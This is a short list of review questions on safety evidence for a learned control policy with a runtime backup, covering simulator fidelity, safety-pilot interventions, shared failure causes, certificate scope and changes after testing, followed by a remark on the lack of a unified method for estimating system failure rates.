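- Has the simulator ever predicted a failure that then happened on hardware? Agreement on hundreds of successes says little about whether it reproduces failures.
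- How often did a person or a filter step in, and what would have happened otherwise? A record without accidents may mostly reflect the skill of a safety pilot who won't be there in service.
- Which sensors, computers and power supplies do the policy and the backup share? Multiplying their failure rates is wrong if one fault can disable both.
- What does the certificate cover? Compliance with F3269 concerns the enclosure and says little about how well the network performs, while a certificate for the network would not show that the loop is stable.
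- What has changed since the tests? The evidence belongs to the version tested, and a retrained network, a heavier load or a new route may each have reopened part of the case.

Reviewers still have no accepted method that combines proofs, simulations, hardware trials and service records into one failure rate for the whole system, accounts for shared causes of failure in the confidence given for that rate, and lets engineers update the result after a change without starting again.
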